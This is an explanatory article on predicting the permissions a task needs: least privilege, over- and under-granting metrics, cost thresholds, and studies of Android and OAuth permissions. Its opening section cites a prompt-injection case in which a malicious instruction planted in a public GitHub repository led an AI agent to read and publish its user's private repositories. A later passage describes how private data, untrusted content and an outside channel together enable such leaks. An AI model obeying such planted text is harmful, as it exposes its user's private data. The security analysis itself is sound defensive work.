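# Can people foresee which permissions a new task will need?

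## Permissions granted before the work begins, and how mistakes are counted

In computing, a permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading a user's calendar. Phone apps, cloud programs, employees and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by choosing and calling software tools) usually receive their permissions before they start work, so whoever grants them has to predict what the work will require. If they grant too few, the work stops until someone adds the missing permissions, and if they grant too many, an error or an intruder can reach resources the job didn't need.

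GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code in separate projects called repositories. Suppose a user asks an AI coding assistant connected to GitHub to summarize the open issues (reported bugs and requests) in one repository. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), this takes two read-only tools on that repository. But the assistant identifies itself to GitHub with a token, which works like a password for programs, and the token may allow far more. If the token carries the set of permissions that GitHub calls `repo`, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. This extra access is dangerous. The paper cites a report of a malicious instruction, planted in a public repository, that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish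 them.

A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack, but it would have been enough for only one task. The user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

People issue broad access tokens for different reasons. Some do not know what the assistant will need. Some know, but the service offers nothing narrower. Others expect most of the access to go unused but grant it anyway to avoid interruptions to the work. All three groups leave unused permissions behind, but only the first failed to foresee what the assistant would need.

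### Scopes, roles and least privilege

Services usually grant permissions in bundles, or scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines as "named groups of permissions" that an app can request. (OAuth is a standard that lets users authorise an app to act on their online accounts without giving it their passwords.) According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories. It also covers collaborators, invitations, the automatic notifications that repositories send to other systems, and some of an organisation's resources, including projects and team memberships. GitHub has narrower scopes for a few purposes, such as marking whether a code change passed its tests, but none that allows only reading private code or issues. So a developer who knows exactly that an app must read the issues of a private repository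 still has to request the right to change the code. GitHub advises developers to build a newer type of app with finer permissions instead.

Organisations bundle permissions for people too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines role-based access control as assigning permissions to roles, which people then receive with the role. Whoever defines a role is therefore predicting which permissions everyone who holds it will need. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might deny reservation agents that list on purpose, so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

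The same tutorial contains the classic statement of least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They compare it with the military rule of "need-to-know" and present it, like their other design principles, as a warning sign for designers rather than an absolute rule.

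The difficulty is in defining "the job". A payroll program's owner can write down its job, but a general assistant's job is whatever its user asks for next. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a related concern about what they called the dynamics of use, meaning how people establish and change the record of who may access what. They wrote that it is fairly easy to design a system that expresses a fixed intention, but that changing authorisations as programs run adds much of the complexity. They thought provisions for such changes were at least as important as the fixed specification.

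### Counting the two errors

Measuring a grantor's predictions requires three sets of permissions. The required set contains the permissions needed for one particular way of doing the task, since another way may need different ones. The granted set contains the permissions actually given, and the used set contains the permissions observed in use during some period. Over-granting means giving a permission that the task does not need, and under-granting means withholding one that it does. Even for a fixed list of operations, there may be no single smallest grant, because scopes can overlap without one containing the other. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) found no single smallest grant for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's published permission tables and for about 30 to 33% of those built from Microsoft's.

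Precision and recall summarise the errors. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task required, and recall is the share of required permissions that were granted.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to arrange a meeting. The task requires five permissions: reading the calendar, creating events, reading contacts, sending mail and booking a room. The manager grants the first four and adds four more that seem related: deleting events, reading mail, editing contacts and reading files. Four of the eight granted permissions were required, so precision is 50%. Four of the five required permissions were granted, so recall is 80%. Granting everything in the office system would have raised recall to 100%, but with much lower precision. If the manager had granted only permission to read the calendar, precision would have been 100% and recall 20%.

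A grant with 80% recall can still fail, because one missing permission can prevent a task from being completed. The chance of missing at least one grows with the number of permissions required. If a grantor remembers each required permission 90% of the time and the omissions are independent, a grant for a task that requires ten permissions will be complete only about 35% of the time. Recall figures are therefore more useful when reported with the number of tasks that were covered completely.

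Precision also depends on the unit of counting. In the GitHub case, two tools out of about 40 is a precision of 5%. If the user has 50 repositories and each tool counts once for each repository, the same token has a precision of two in about 2,000, or 0.1%. Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as an operation paired with a resource, which is closer to the second way of counting. Anyone comparing figures from different systems has to check what each investigator counted as one permission.

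Sanders and Yue (2019) write in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* that access control "can be viewed as a prediction problem." Using 4.7 million logged events from the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS), they automatically generated access rules from one period and scored them on the next. A permission that the rules granted was a true positive if someone used it and a false positive if nobody did. A permission that the rules denied was a false negative if someone tried to use it. They kept recall as their measure of under-granting but dropped precision, because their rules could refer to any combination of user, operation, resource and circumstance. There are far more such combinations than events in any log, so false positives far outnumber true positives.

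Instead, they used the false positive rate, the share of unexercised permissions that the rules nevertheless granted. This measure can make a policy look accurate even when it grants far too many permissions. For example, if a system has a million possible permissions and a policy grants 1,000, but people use only 10 of those, the precision is 1% while the false positive rate is only about 0.1%.

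### Why records of use mislead

Both ratios depend on the required set, which hardly anybody has, so organisations use logs instead. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) are open about this substitution in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*. They built a tool at AWS that narrows a customer's access policy to fit the requests in the customer's log, on the premise that an action that never appears there is "probably not necessary". This premise is sensible for tidying up old permissions, but logged use is a weak measure of need. The right to restore a backup may go unused in any 90-day log and still be essential after a disk fails. A program can also use a permission it could have done without.

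A worse problem is that scoring an existing grant against its own record of use always gives a recall of 100%, because nobody can successfully use a permission they do not hold. Records of refused requests help somewhat, but people who know they lack a permission may never try to use it.

Researchers who derive access policies from logs constantly have to work with missing information. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) warns that logs give "just an incomplete view" of who should hold which permissions; one set of logs in its experiments covered barely 7% of all possible requests. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) reports that when a log reflects 60% of the entitlements people ought to have, a policy that grants exactly what the log contains has a similarity of 0.6 to the right one, and the difference consists entirely of permissions it fails to grant.

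A more direct way to test whether a task needs a permission is to remove it and see what breaks. Logs of ordinary use don't measure this need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to coding agents that follow written project instructions. Its system removes one permission at a time, runs the same task with and without it, and checks both results with functional tests. If both pass, the permission was unnecessary for that task, though other tasks may still need it. Because the system removes permissions one at a time, two permissions that can substitute for each other will each look unnecessary, even though removing both would break the task.

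Missing permissions are noticed sooner than excess ones, because an employee without a needed permission complains the same day, while hardly anyone complains about having too many. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar asymmetry in faults in the design of protection mechanisms. They recommended that systems refuse access by default and list only what they permit, a principle they named fail-safe defaults. A mistake in such a system tends to produce a wrongful refusal, which will be "quickly detected". In a system that lists what it forbids, a mistake tends to produce a wrongful allowance, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

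Suppose an administrator gives a new employee 50 permissions, of which 10 are surplus, and forgets 10 that the job requires. Precision and recall both start at 80%. Over the next few months, the employee notices and gets the 10 missing permissions, but nobody removes the surplus. An auditor would then find 60 permissions, 10 of them unnecessary and none missing, and would probably conclude that the administrator tends to grant too much, even though the administrator forgot as many permissions as they granted unnecessarily. Permissions that were needed at first also become surplus when projects end, unless somebody removes them. A fair test of foresight therefore needs the original grant and a dated record of every later addition, which a list of current permissions doesn't include.

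### When granting too much is the better bet

A person can grant a permission that will probably go unused and still have judged the odds correctly, just as someone can carry an umbrella knowing that the chance of rain is only one in five.

Let p be the chance that the work will need a certain permission. Write C_over for the cost of granting it needlessly and C_under for the cost of withholding it when the work needs it. Granting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Withholding goes wrong with probability p and has an expected cost of p × C_under. Granting is the cheaper choice when

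(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under,

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

This is the standard threshold for decisions in which the two possible errors do different amounts of harm. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it step by step, following *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Elkan stresses that it can be right to act as if the less likely case were true. For example, a bank may refuse a very large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The derivation assigns zero loss to both correct decisions, which is valid as long as each C stands for the extra loss from the error compared with the correct decision. A permission that the work needs can still be abused, for instance, so C_under should be the loss from withholding it minus the expected loss from abuse.

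Suppose a needless grant causes a loss of 2 units and a missing permission a loss of 100. Granting a permission then makes sense when the chance of needing it exceeds 2/102, or about 2%. If there are 1,000 permissions and each has a 3% chance of being needed, the expected loss is 0.97 × 2 = 1.94 from granting one and 0.03 × 100 = 3 from withholding it. The grantor therefore grants all 1,000 and expects about 30 to be needed. An auditor would report about 97% of the access as surplus, even though every estimate behind it was correct.

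So low use alone does not prove poor foresight, but hedging can explain it only up to a point. A grantor who follows the rule never gives a permission whose chance of being needed is below the threshold, so in the long run the share of permissions in use should not fall below the threshold either. Parkinson and colleagues quote one vendor's study of cloud systems, in which identities use only 1% of their permissions. Accurate hedging could explain that figure only if a missing permission does at least 99 times as much harm as a surplus one, or if the study's log was too short to catch the rare uses. Harms may be that unequal in some systems, but someone would have to show it.

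*Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty*, by Molloy, Dickens and colleagues (2011), shows how far the threshold can move. They built a prototype that guessed whether a request for access was legitimate. This differs from predicting whether a need will arise, but the arithmetic is the same. Their model counts the damage from wrongly allowing a request, the loss from wrongly refusing one and the gain from rightly allowing one. Allowing a request is better than refusing it when the probability that it is legitimate exceeds the damage divided by the sum of all three. They chose relative values for three settings in their simulations, and the thresholds in the last column follow from those values. The unit is the cost of one query to a central authority that knows the right answer.

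| Setting | Damage if wrongly allowed | Loss if wrongly refused | Gain if rightly allowed | Allow above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial application | 40 | 0 | 4 | 91% |
| Military | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| Service provider | 2 | 100 | 10 | 1.8% |

Three administrators with identical beliefs about a request could thus make different decisions, and each would be right. The values were invented for a simulation, and real ones are hard to obtain. Card companies can state their losses in money. Molloy and colleagues contrast this with a soldier who asks for secret documents, where a refusal may lose a battle and a leak may lose the trust of informants. To use the rule, someone has to convert both losses into the same unit.

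The rule also counts each permission separately, which understates the risk of large grants. Parkinson and colleagues describe how an agent with access to private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world can leak secrets on an attacker's instructions, while any one of the three may be harmless. A thousand surplus permissions can therefore be much more than a thousand times as harmful as one. Sanders and Yue note that the risk of misuse also rises the longer an unnecessary permission exists. Counting separately can overstate the harm of missing permissions, since a task that lacks two may stop only once.

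There is some testimony that organisations deliberately grant more access than they expect to need. According to the abstract of a US National Science Foundation research award, reproduced on the website Grantome, even security-conscious organisations typically "grossly overprovision" access so that people can respond to unexpected opportunities and challenges. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, describe access policies as "always imperfect", a balance between the risk of granting too much and the effort of correcting for too little. D'Antoni and colleagues give a more mixed account of why AWS customers write lax policies. Early in development, customers want to move fast. Later, some do not know exactly which permissions their application needs, and some do not fully understand the policy language, so they may grant the wrong permissions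 even when they understand the task perfectly.

### Finished programs, known jobs and new tasks

How much foresight a grant demands depends on what already exists when the grantor sits down to write it.

An analyst can work out which permissions a finished program needs by tracing the operations in its code, without predicting anything. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) reports such an analysis for serverless applications, cloud programs made of small functions that the provider runs on demand. A tool named PrivLess inferred the minimal permissions from the way the functions interact and compared them with what the developers had granted. In 376 applications, 47.7% of the total, the developers had granted more than the minimum. Much of the excess came from convenience. Most developers had written one policy for the whole application, and PrivLess could cut the permissions in those applications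 by 74%, compared with 41% where developers had written a separate policy for each function. If PrivLess infers the needs correctly, uncertainty about future needs cannot explain the excess, because the code already contained the necessary information. The developers did not use it, or did not think it worth the trouble.

Permissions are harder to foresee when the job is known but its tasks vary. D'Antoni and colleagues use the example of an instructor, Emma, who sets up cloud storage for a course. She knows that teaching assistants will list, download and upload student work. She does not yet know the folder name, the encryption key or the network addresses from which the assistants will connect, so she leaves these open. She then holds practice sessions, and the tool uses their log to restrict the assistants to one folder tree, one key and one range of addresses. It also replaces a general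 right to every "get" operation with the single operation they used.

Experience works well here because next week's grading resembles this week's. When D'Antoni and colleagues tried the tool on real AWS accounts, the narrowed policies still allowed every request in a held-back part of the log. But those requests came from the same roles doing the same jobs, and all had succeeded under the old, wider policy, so the test gives little evidence about a day when the job changes. Hospitals have many such days. *An approach to access control under uncertainty* concludes that in settings like healthcare a fixed policy will be suboptimal however comprehensive it is, partly because a legitimate request may be refused when the administrator did not anticipate the need.

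A new task has no code to analyse and no history to consult. When the coding assistant starts on the failing build, nobody knows whether the fault lies in the code, in a setting or in a library in another repository. Each possibility calls for different permissions, and the agent finds out which it needs by working. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an agent's needs may change as the work reveals new subgoals. The user grants permissions having seen only the request, and Surapani and colleagues note that planning steps, retrieved documents and the output of earlier tools can all come between that request and the action that needs authorisation.

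The cost rule is of limited help here because it needs a probability for every permission, and for a new task those probabilities are guesses. Some permissions will have no estimate at all because the grantor never thought of them. Where the default is refusal, such a permission stays withheld, even if granting it would have carried almost no risk and its absence stops the work. A broad scope like `repo` covers many of these forgotten needs by accident. That breadth is much of its appeal, but it is also why the assistant that only had to summarise some issues ended up with write access to every repository its user owns.

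## What Android developers asked for and what their apps needed

Android apps are about the easiest test of whether people can name the permissions a program needs, because a published app is finished and its needs can in principle be read from its code. The same is true of the serverless applications that PrivLess analysed.

Every Android app contains a manifest, a file where the developer lists the permissions the app may use. Android blocks any action that requires an unlisted permission. Before Android 6.0, released in late 2015, users saw the sensitive permissions when they installed an app and had to accept them all or cancel. Apps built for Android 6.0 or later request sensitive permissions (Android calls them "dangerous") while running, usually when they first need them, and a user can refuse one and keep using the app. Android still grants less sensitive permissions, such as internet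 access, at installation without asking. The change let users decide later and with more context, but developers still have to list every permission in the manifest before they publish.

### Measuring the excess

To check a developer's list of permissions, an investigator has to know which permission each Android function requires. Android had no central record of this because the permission checks were scattered through the system's code. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) worked out the requirements by experiment.

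They altered a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then called the system's functions automatically to see which checks appeared. They began with Randoop, a program that builds tests by feeding the results of some functions into others. Randoop ran 60% of Android's 16,732 functions without an error. It failed on functions that expect unusual inputs or must be called in a set order, so the team wrote a second test generator whose tests a person could edit. This raised coverage to 85% overall, and to nearly 100% in the parts of the system where they had found at least one permission check. Finally, they ran each test with and without the permission, and confirmed the entry if the call worked only with the permission.

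They used this map to build Stowaway, a tool that finds the system functions, stored data and system messages a published app's code uses, then looks up the permissions they require. The result is meant to be the largest set of permissions the app could need. Stowaway cannot detect whether an app reads or changes the data in a given store, so it includes the permissions for both. It also includes permissions for functions in code that never runs. A permission that is on the developer's list but not in this set is therefore probably unnecessary.

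The main risk of a false alarm comes from reflection, in which a program calls a function whose name it works out while running. Stowaway can miss such a call and wrongly report that the app doesn't need the permission. Felt and colleagues therefore separated the 795 apps in which they had accounted for every reflective call from the 105 in which they had not. Stowaway issued warnings for 32.7% of the 795 and 53.3% of the 105.

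They also examined 40 other apps by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of these for a total of 42 unnecessary permissions, and the manual check confirmed 39 of those permissions, in 17 apps. All three false alarms came from gaps in the map. One app, for instance, displayed a web page that asked for the phone's location. If the same error rate holds for the 795 apps, about 30% of them requested unnecessary permissions, though 40 apps are too few to establish how common the problem is.

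The excess was usually small. Of the apps with unnecessary permissions, 56% had just one extra and 94% had four or fewer. Android defined 134 permissions at the time.

These figures leave out the permissions that developers forgot. An app without a permission it needs typically crashes, so developers are likely to fix such omissions before they publish. Nobody can therefore calculate the recall of their first attempts from published apps. The fixes may also add unneeded permissions. Stevens, Ganz and colleagues (2013), in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*, suggest that developers may feel compelled to include more permissions than they need so that users don't experience crashes.

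### Knowing the program but not the permissions

A developer can know exactly what an app does and still not know which permissions it needs. In 2011 this was hard to find out, because Android's documentation stated permission requirements for only 78 functions, whereas Felt and colleagues found permission checks in 1,259. Six of the 78 entries did not match their test results. One listed a permission, `ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES`, that did not exist, and five of the 900 apps in their automated analysis requested it.

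Where the documentation lacked the answer, developers seem to have guessed from the permissions' names. The permissions for checking network state and Wi-Fi state have similar names but apply to different functions. Of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi permission unnecessarily, 71% needed the network permission. Developers also requested permissions for functions related to the ones their apps used. For example, changing certain phone settings requires a permission but reading them does not, and two apps in the manual review requested that permission though they only read settings.

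Developers also requested permissions for tasks that their apps handed to other apps. An app that opens the phone's own camera app to take a picture doesn't need the camera permission, because the camera app takes the picture. Of the apps that requested this permission without needing it, 81% opened the camera app in this way. Of those that requested internet access without needing it, 82% opened a web page in the browser, and of those that requested permission to make calls without needing it, 44% opened the phone's dialler. Other developers copied incorrect advice from message boards or forgot to remove permissions they had added for testing.

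Felt and colleagues conclude that developers tried to follow least privilege but failed because they were confused. They cite the small number of extra permissions per app, which is fairly weak evidence, since a developer who deliberately reserved a permission for a planned feature would also have only one or two extras. The useless requests are more convincing, because nobody gains anything by requesting a permission that Android will not grant or no longer uses. About 9% of the apps with unnecessary permissions requested ones that standard Android reserves for the phone's manufacturer and silently refuses to everyone else. Another 8% requested location permissions that Android had deprecated in 2008, and all but one of these apps no longer supported the versions that had used them.

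Interviews suggest that the confusion has lasted. For *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid interviewed 19 app developers, most of whom were satisfied with the overall process of adding permissions. But some included several similar permissions to avoid crashes or a missed use, only because they could not tell which one gave access to what. Developers also acquired permissions through libraries, ready-made code by other people that they build into their apps. One recalled being puzzled by a warning from Google's app store, Google Play, about permissions that had come from a library: "I have never put these permissions inside the app". The interviewees said they rarely removed permissions after adding them. Interviews with 19 volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, but they can reveal motives that an analysis of code cannot detect.

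Stevens and colleagues looked for signs that better information reduces the errors. They ran Stowaway on 10,300 free apps and counted about 5,300 questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that mentioned Android permissions. In the model they fitted across 94 permissions, a permission that developers request ten times as often has only about four times as many unnecessary requests. They suggest that popular permissions benefit from having more public examples. The examples they checked by hand almost always listed only the permissions the code needed.

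One of their comparisons fits this well. Of the 429 apps that requested the obscure permission `ACCESS_LOCATION_EXTRA_COMMANDS`, almost none needed it, while only 3% of requests for the two common location permissions were unnecessary. But developers could use popular permissions correctly more often even if nobody read the forum, because a permission may be popular due to many apps needing what it protects. Stevens and colleagues also expected more mistakes where several permissions govern the same part of Android, but found no such effect.

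### Asking early for permissions an app might want later

Most successful apps change after their first version, and the permissions they need can change too. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012) followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes in Android accounted for only 19 of these 1,040 additions and removals, so the rest came from decisions about the apps.

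Apps also accumulated unnecessary permissions. Wei and colleagues report that 25.2% of the apps had too many permissions from the start and kept them, and another 19.6% came to have too many as they added more. Only 11.6% started with too many and later stopped having an excess. The growth may be somewhat overstated, because Wei and colleagues used Stowaway, a tool whose permission map came from Android 2.2. Stevens and colleagues found that Stowaway flags any permission missing from its map as unnecessary. Android added the permission for near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payments, after version 2.2, and it was among the permissions most often added by apps that Stowaway began to flag. In Stevens and colleagues' own sample, leaving out permissions missing from the map reduced the share of apps with unnecessary permissions from 44% to 39%.

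Under the install-time system, developers had a good reason to request more permissions than the current version of an app needed. Felt and colleagues point out that an app did not update automatically if its new version requested additional permissions. The user had to approve the update first, and some users would stay on the old version. A developer who expected to add a feature that used contacts could avoid this by requesting access to contacts in advance. In terms of the cost rule, an extra permission did the developer little harm, while a missing one could delay an update.

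It is uncertain how many developers did this. Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, write that most developers habitually requested extra permissions in early releases, but they don't measure the habit. It had some limit, because developers would not have needed to add permissions as often as Wei and colleagues found if they had routinely requested everything they would later want. Either they didn't foresee the later features, or they did and chose not to ask in advance.

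The move to runtime requests offers better evidence that developers deliberately requested more permissions than their apps needed, because Google gave them about three years to adopt it. Until then, an app built for an older version of Android could still get all its permissions at installation, even on a new phone. In *Delaying Informed Consent*, Mayya and Viswanathan (2019) tracked 13,599 popular apps each month from April 2016 to March 2018. They grouped apps with similar uses and called a permission essential if more than 75% of the apps in a group requested it. Apps with relatively many non-essential sensitive permissions adopted the new system later, while essential permissions made no significant difference. The apps that delayed had not been slow to adopt the previous version of Android, which still handled permission requests at installation.

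Mayya and Viswanathan infer that these developers delayed to keep access that users might refuse if asked for each permission separately. The work of rewriting an app is a less plausible explanation, since a developer has to write a runtime request for an essential permission too. But "essential" here means common among similar apps. An app with an unusual feature may need a permission that few of its competitors request, and its developer might delay for fear that users would not understand the request. Compared with similar apps that had not switched, apps that did switch dropped about 6% of their non-essential sensitive permissions. The prospect of separate requests therefore led developers to give up only a small share of them.

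Runtime requests also gave developers less reason to ask for permissions early, partly because of how Android groups permissions. Once a user has allowed an app to read contacts, for example, a later version can obtain another permission in the contacts group without asking again. Calciati and colleagues found that about 17% of the apps in their study gained at least one sensitive permission this way, and that the apps' code used somewhat over half of the permissions gained. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) reports the same 17% among 2.24 million apps with more than one version, and confirms that Android 16 still allows this. Developers who could add a permission later without asking users again still added many that their apps did not appear to use, so avoiding another approval cannot have been the reason for adding those.

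### What developers did when Google questioned their requests

In August 2017, Google began warning developers when their apps requested permissions that were rare among similar apps. Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*. For each app, a language model used store descriptions and records of which apps users viewed together to find 150 to 200 others with similar functions. If the app requested a permission that fewer than 1% of these others requested (3% from September 2018), Google privately told the developer how rare it was and suggested removing it if it wasn't necessary. This warning appeared in the report that Google Play provides before publication, and developers could ignore it.

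By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and they had since removed at least one permission from 59% of those apps. They removed 45,866 permissions that Google had not questioned, but only 5,725 (20%) of the 28,446 named in the warnings. The response also varied greatly by permission. Developers who were warned about camera access removed it from only 7% of the apps, compared with 65% for access to the list of accounts on the phone.

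Many developers would have removed permissions anyway. Peddinti and colleagues compared the warned apps with about 12,000 that made equally unusual requests but whose developers did not receive Google's report, and found that 45% of the unwarned apps also dropped at least one permission. The warning may therefore explain the difference of about 14 percentage points between the groups. This is uncertain because Google did not assign developers to the groups at random, and those who received the report may have been more careful to begin with. The warned apps also removed more permissions on average, 2.7 each against 1.7.

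The results suggest that neglect causes part of the excess. If a developer drops a permission after a message that contains no new facts about the app's code, the app probably didn't need it, and the developer could have found this out earlier. The many removals that Google had not suggested are consistent with neglect, since a warning about one permission may have led developers to review the whole list. But Google also warned in the message that unnecessary permissions could make an app less visible in the store. This would have given developers who were collecting extra data on purpose a reason to stop, so the experiment cannot distinguish neglect from deliberate data collection. Some of the remaining 80% of questioned permissions may have been necessary, because some apps differ from their competitors. Comparison with similar apps also cannot detect an unnecessary permission that all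 of them request.

### The excess in recent apps

Unnecessary permissions are still common. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), a study of nearly 10,000 apps, found that 1,952 of them (19.77%) declared permissions that their code did not use, for a total of 3,497 unused permissions. About 40% of these gave access to personal information, such as messages or broad access to stored files. Others were leftovers, including one that Android deprecated in version 5.0. The study also found that 7.56% of apps may have asked users for a permission before the app needed it, which suggests that some developers still ask early even when Android lets them wait.

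This is a smaller share than the third that Felt and colleagues found in 2011, but it may not be an improvement, because the studies used different tools on different collections of apps. The choice of tool can greatly affect the result. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) reports that the American shopping apps in its small sample declared about 20 permissions each on average and used about seven, a precision of roughly 35%. Shopping apps may request more unused permissions than other apps do, but the gap between two surplus permissions in one app out of five and 13 in the average app probably has a lot to do with how the tools count.

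The same study found that the code in each app would use an average of nearly eight permissions the developer had not declared, often because of libraries. These were probably not all real needs, since the apps would then presumably fail constantly. It is more likely that the apps called only a few of the many functions in each library. Even a finished app's code is therefore an imperfect guide to the permissions it needs.

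*A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) examined 5,028 apps from 2019 to 2023 and found that harmless apps requested more permissions over time, which it attributes to added functions. Malicious apps requested fewer, apparently to avoid detection, which suggests that a short list of permissions does not mean an app is harmless. These counts of requests do not show how many permissions the apps needed.

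### What users expected apps to request

Users have a harder job than developers, since they see only an app's name, its description and perhaps some reviews. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, measured how well users predict which permissions an app will request. For 30 days, 1,719 participants in ten countries and regions ran a research app on their own phones. After many of the occasions when a participant installed a new app, the research app asked which permissions they thought the new app required, then recorded which ones it requested.

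The table gives results for the six kinds of permission that apps requested most often. The first three columns of figures divide all cases in which the participant expected the permission, the app requested it, or both. Precision and recall follow from these figures, with the participants' expectations treated as predictions.

| Permission | Expected and requested | Expected only | Requested only | Precision | Recall |
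|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 15% | 73% | 12% | 17% | 56% |
| Contacts | 11% | 78% | 11% | 12% | 50% |
| Location | 20% | 68% | 12% | 23% | 63% |
| Microphone | 14% | 77% | 9% | 15% | 61% |
| Phone | 7% | 83% | 10% | 8% | 41% |
| Storage | 16% | 75% | 9% | 18% | 64% |

Participants expected far more permission requests than they received, yet failed to predict between about a third and three fifths of those they did receive. Cao and colleagues suspect that people expect unnecessary requests because they have become used to them. The precision figures may somewhat understate how accurate the expectations were. For example, a participant who correctly expected an app to request the microphone for a voice feature would be counted as wrong if they never tried that feature. The study also compared expectations with what apps requested, and the research on developers shows that apps don't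 always need what they request.

Predictions seemed to improve with use. When an app asked for a permission while running, participants said they had expected the request in 72% of cases. In a quarter of the cases with answers from both installation and the time of the request, they had not expected the permission at installation but did by the time the app asked for it. They refused 26.9% of the requests that surprised them and 12.2% of those they had expected, so a developer with a real but unobvious need is more likely to be refused. However, participants were asked whether they had expected a request just after seeing it and deciding on it, when it is easy to believe that one had expected it all along.

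## Access that apps request to online accounts through OAuth

Many apps work with data that people keep in online accounts, such as a calendar at Google or code at GitHub. These apps usually get access through OAuth. As with an Android manifest, the developer decides in advance what to request, but can choose only among the scopes that the service offers.

### From the request to the token

*Empirical Analysis and Privacy Implications in OAuth-based Single Sign-On Systems* (Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2021) describes the usual sequence. The developer registers the app with a service, such as Google, and receives an identifier and a secret. When a user clicks "Sign in with Google", the app sends the user's browser to Google with a request for specific scopes. Google asks the user to log in and shows a consent screen that lists the requested access. If the user agrees, Google returns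 a code, and the app's server exchanges this code and its secret for an access token. The app sends the token with every later request for data, and Google checks it before answering.

Access tokens expire, but a service can also issue a refresh token, which lets the app get a new access token, with the same scopes or fewer, without asking the user again. Unlike an authorisation tied to a single task, this access can last for years unless the user or the service revokes it. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most services end an app's access only after six months without use, and that a few never do.

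When a developer asks for too much, users could refuse the permissions the app doesn't need, but most services make them accept or reject the whole list. Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen, in *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething* (2023), found 33 services in use for website logins, and only five let users grant some scopes and refuse others. Facebook was one of the five, but users had to click through to a second window to choose, and every scope there was already ticked.

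### What websites request at login

Logging a user in is about the simplest task for an OAuth app, since the website only needs to know who the user is. In October 2021, Dimova and colleagues crawled 100,000 popular websites and found 6,211 that offered an OAuth login. Of these, 1,151 (18.53%) requested at least one scope that they called non-minimal.

A scope was minimal if it gave a website the least data that the service let any website request, and non-minimal if it gave more. The minimum differed between services. Twitter's minimal scope let a website read the user's tweets, account settings and list of blocked accounts, while a request for a Facebook user's birthday counted as non-minimal. The classification also didn't depend on what the website needed. A dating site may need a user's age to find matches, but asking Facebook for the user's birthday still counted as non-minimal. A shop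 that used Twitter login only to identify customers also got their tweets, but its request could still count as minimal. The 18.53% is therefore the share of websites that asked for more than the minimum, not the share that asked for more than they needed.

To better estimate what access websites need, Dimova and colleagues took 100 of the websites with non-minimal requests and cut the scopes to the minimum before logging in. (Their abstract calls this revoking access, but the websites never received the extra access.) The change had no visible effect on 65 websites. Another 24 let the investigators in and then asked them to type in the missing information, though eight of these asked for it even when they had received the scope. The login failed on nine websites, and two showed an error message. The investigators therefore saw no sign that 73 of the 100 websites (the 65 plus the eight) used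 the extra data.

The researchers looked only at the page that followed the login, so a scope that a website needs for a later feature, such as posting a photo, would have seemed unnecessary. They also note that users cannot alter Twitter's scopes in this way, so the result presumably applies to the other services. Separately, they spent ten minutes using the features of each of 100 websites, and none requested further scopes after the login, so websites apparently request all the scopes they will use at the start.

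Websites that accept several login services provide another test, because they have to work whichever service the user picks. Of 3,000 such websites, 706 (23.53%) demanded strictly more through one service than through another. Among the 487 that accepted both Google and Facebook, 136 requested the user's birthday through Facebook but only 30 through Google. At least 106 of these websites therefore asked Facebook users for a birthday that they did not need from Google users, unless some asked Google users for it in a form. Morkonda and colleagues found similar inconsistencies on popular websites in five countries.

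In the scope-cutting test, about 28% of the websites with a Facebook login requested scopes that never appeared on the consent screen, so those requests could not have benefited anyone. Dimova and colleagues suspect that these websites had not completed the review that Facebook requires for such scopes. Android developers made a similar mistake by requesting permissions that Android reserves for phone manufacturers.

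Websites had nevertheless come to request less access at login over the previous years. *A Longitudinal Characterization of the Third-Party Authentication Landscape* (Järpehult, Josefsson Ågren and colleagues, 2022) recorded by hand what popular websites requested between 2014 and 2021. In 2014 and 2015, all but two of the logins through Facebook, Google and Twitter requested more than basic information such as a name and email address. By October 2019, all the Google logins and 43 of the 51 Facebook logins requested only basic information. The Facebook share had fallen to 31 of 44 by April 2021.

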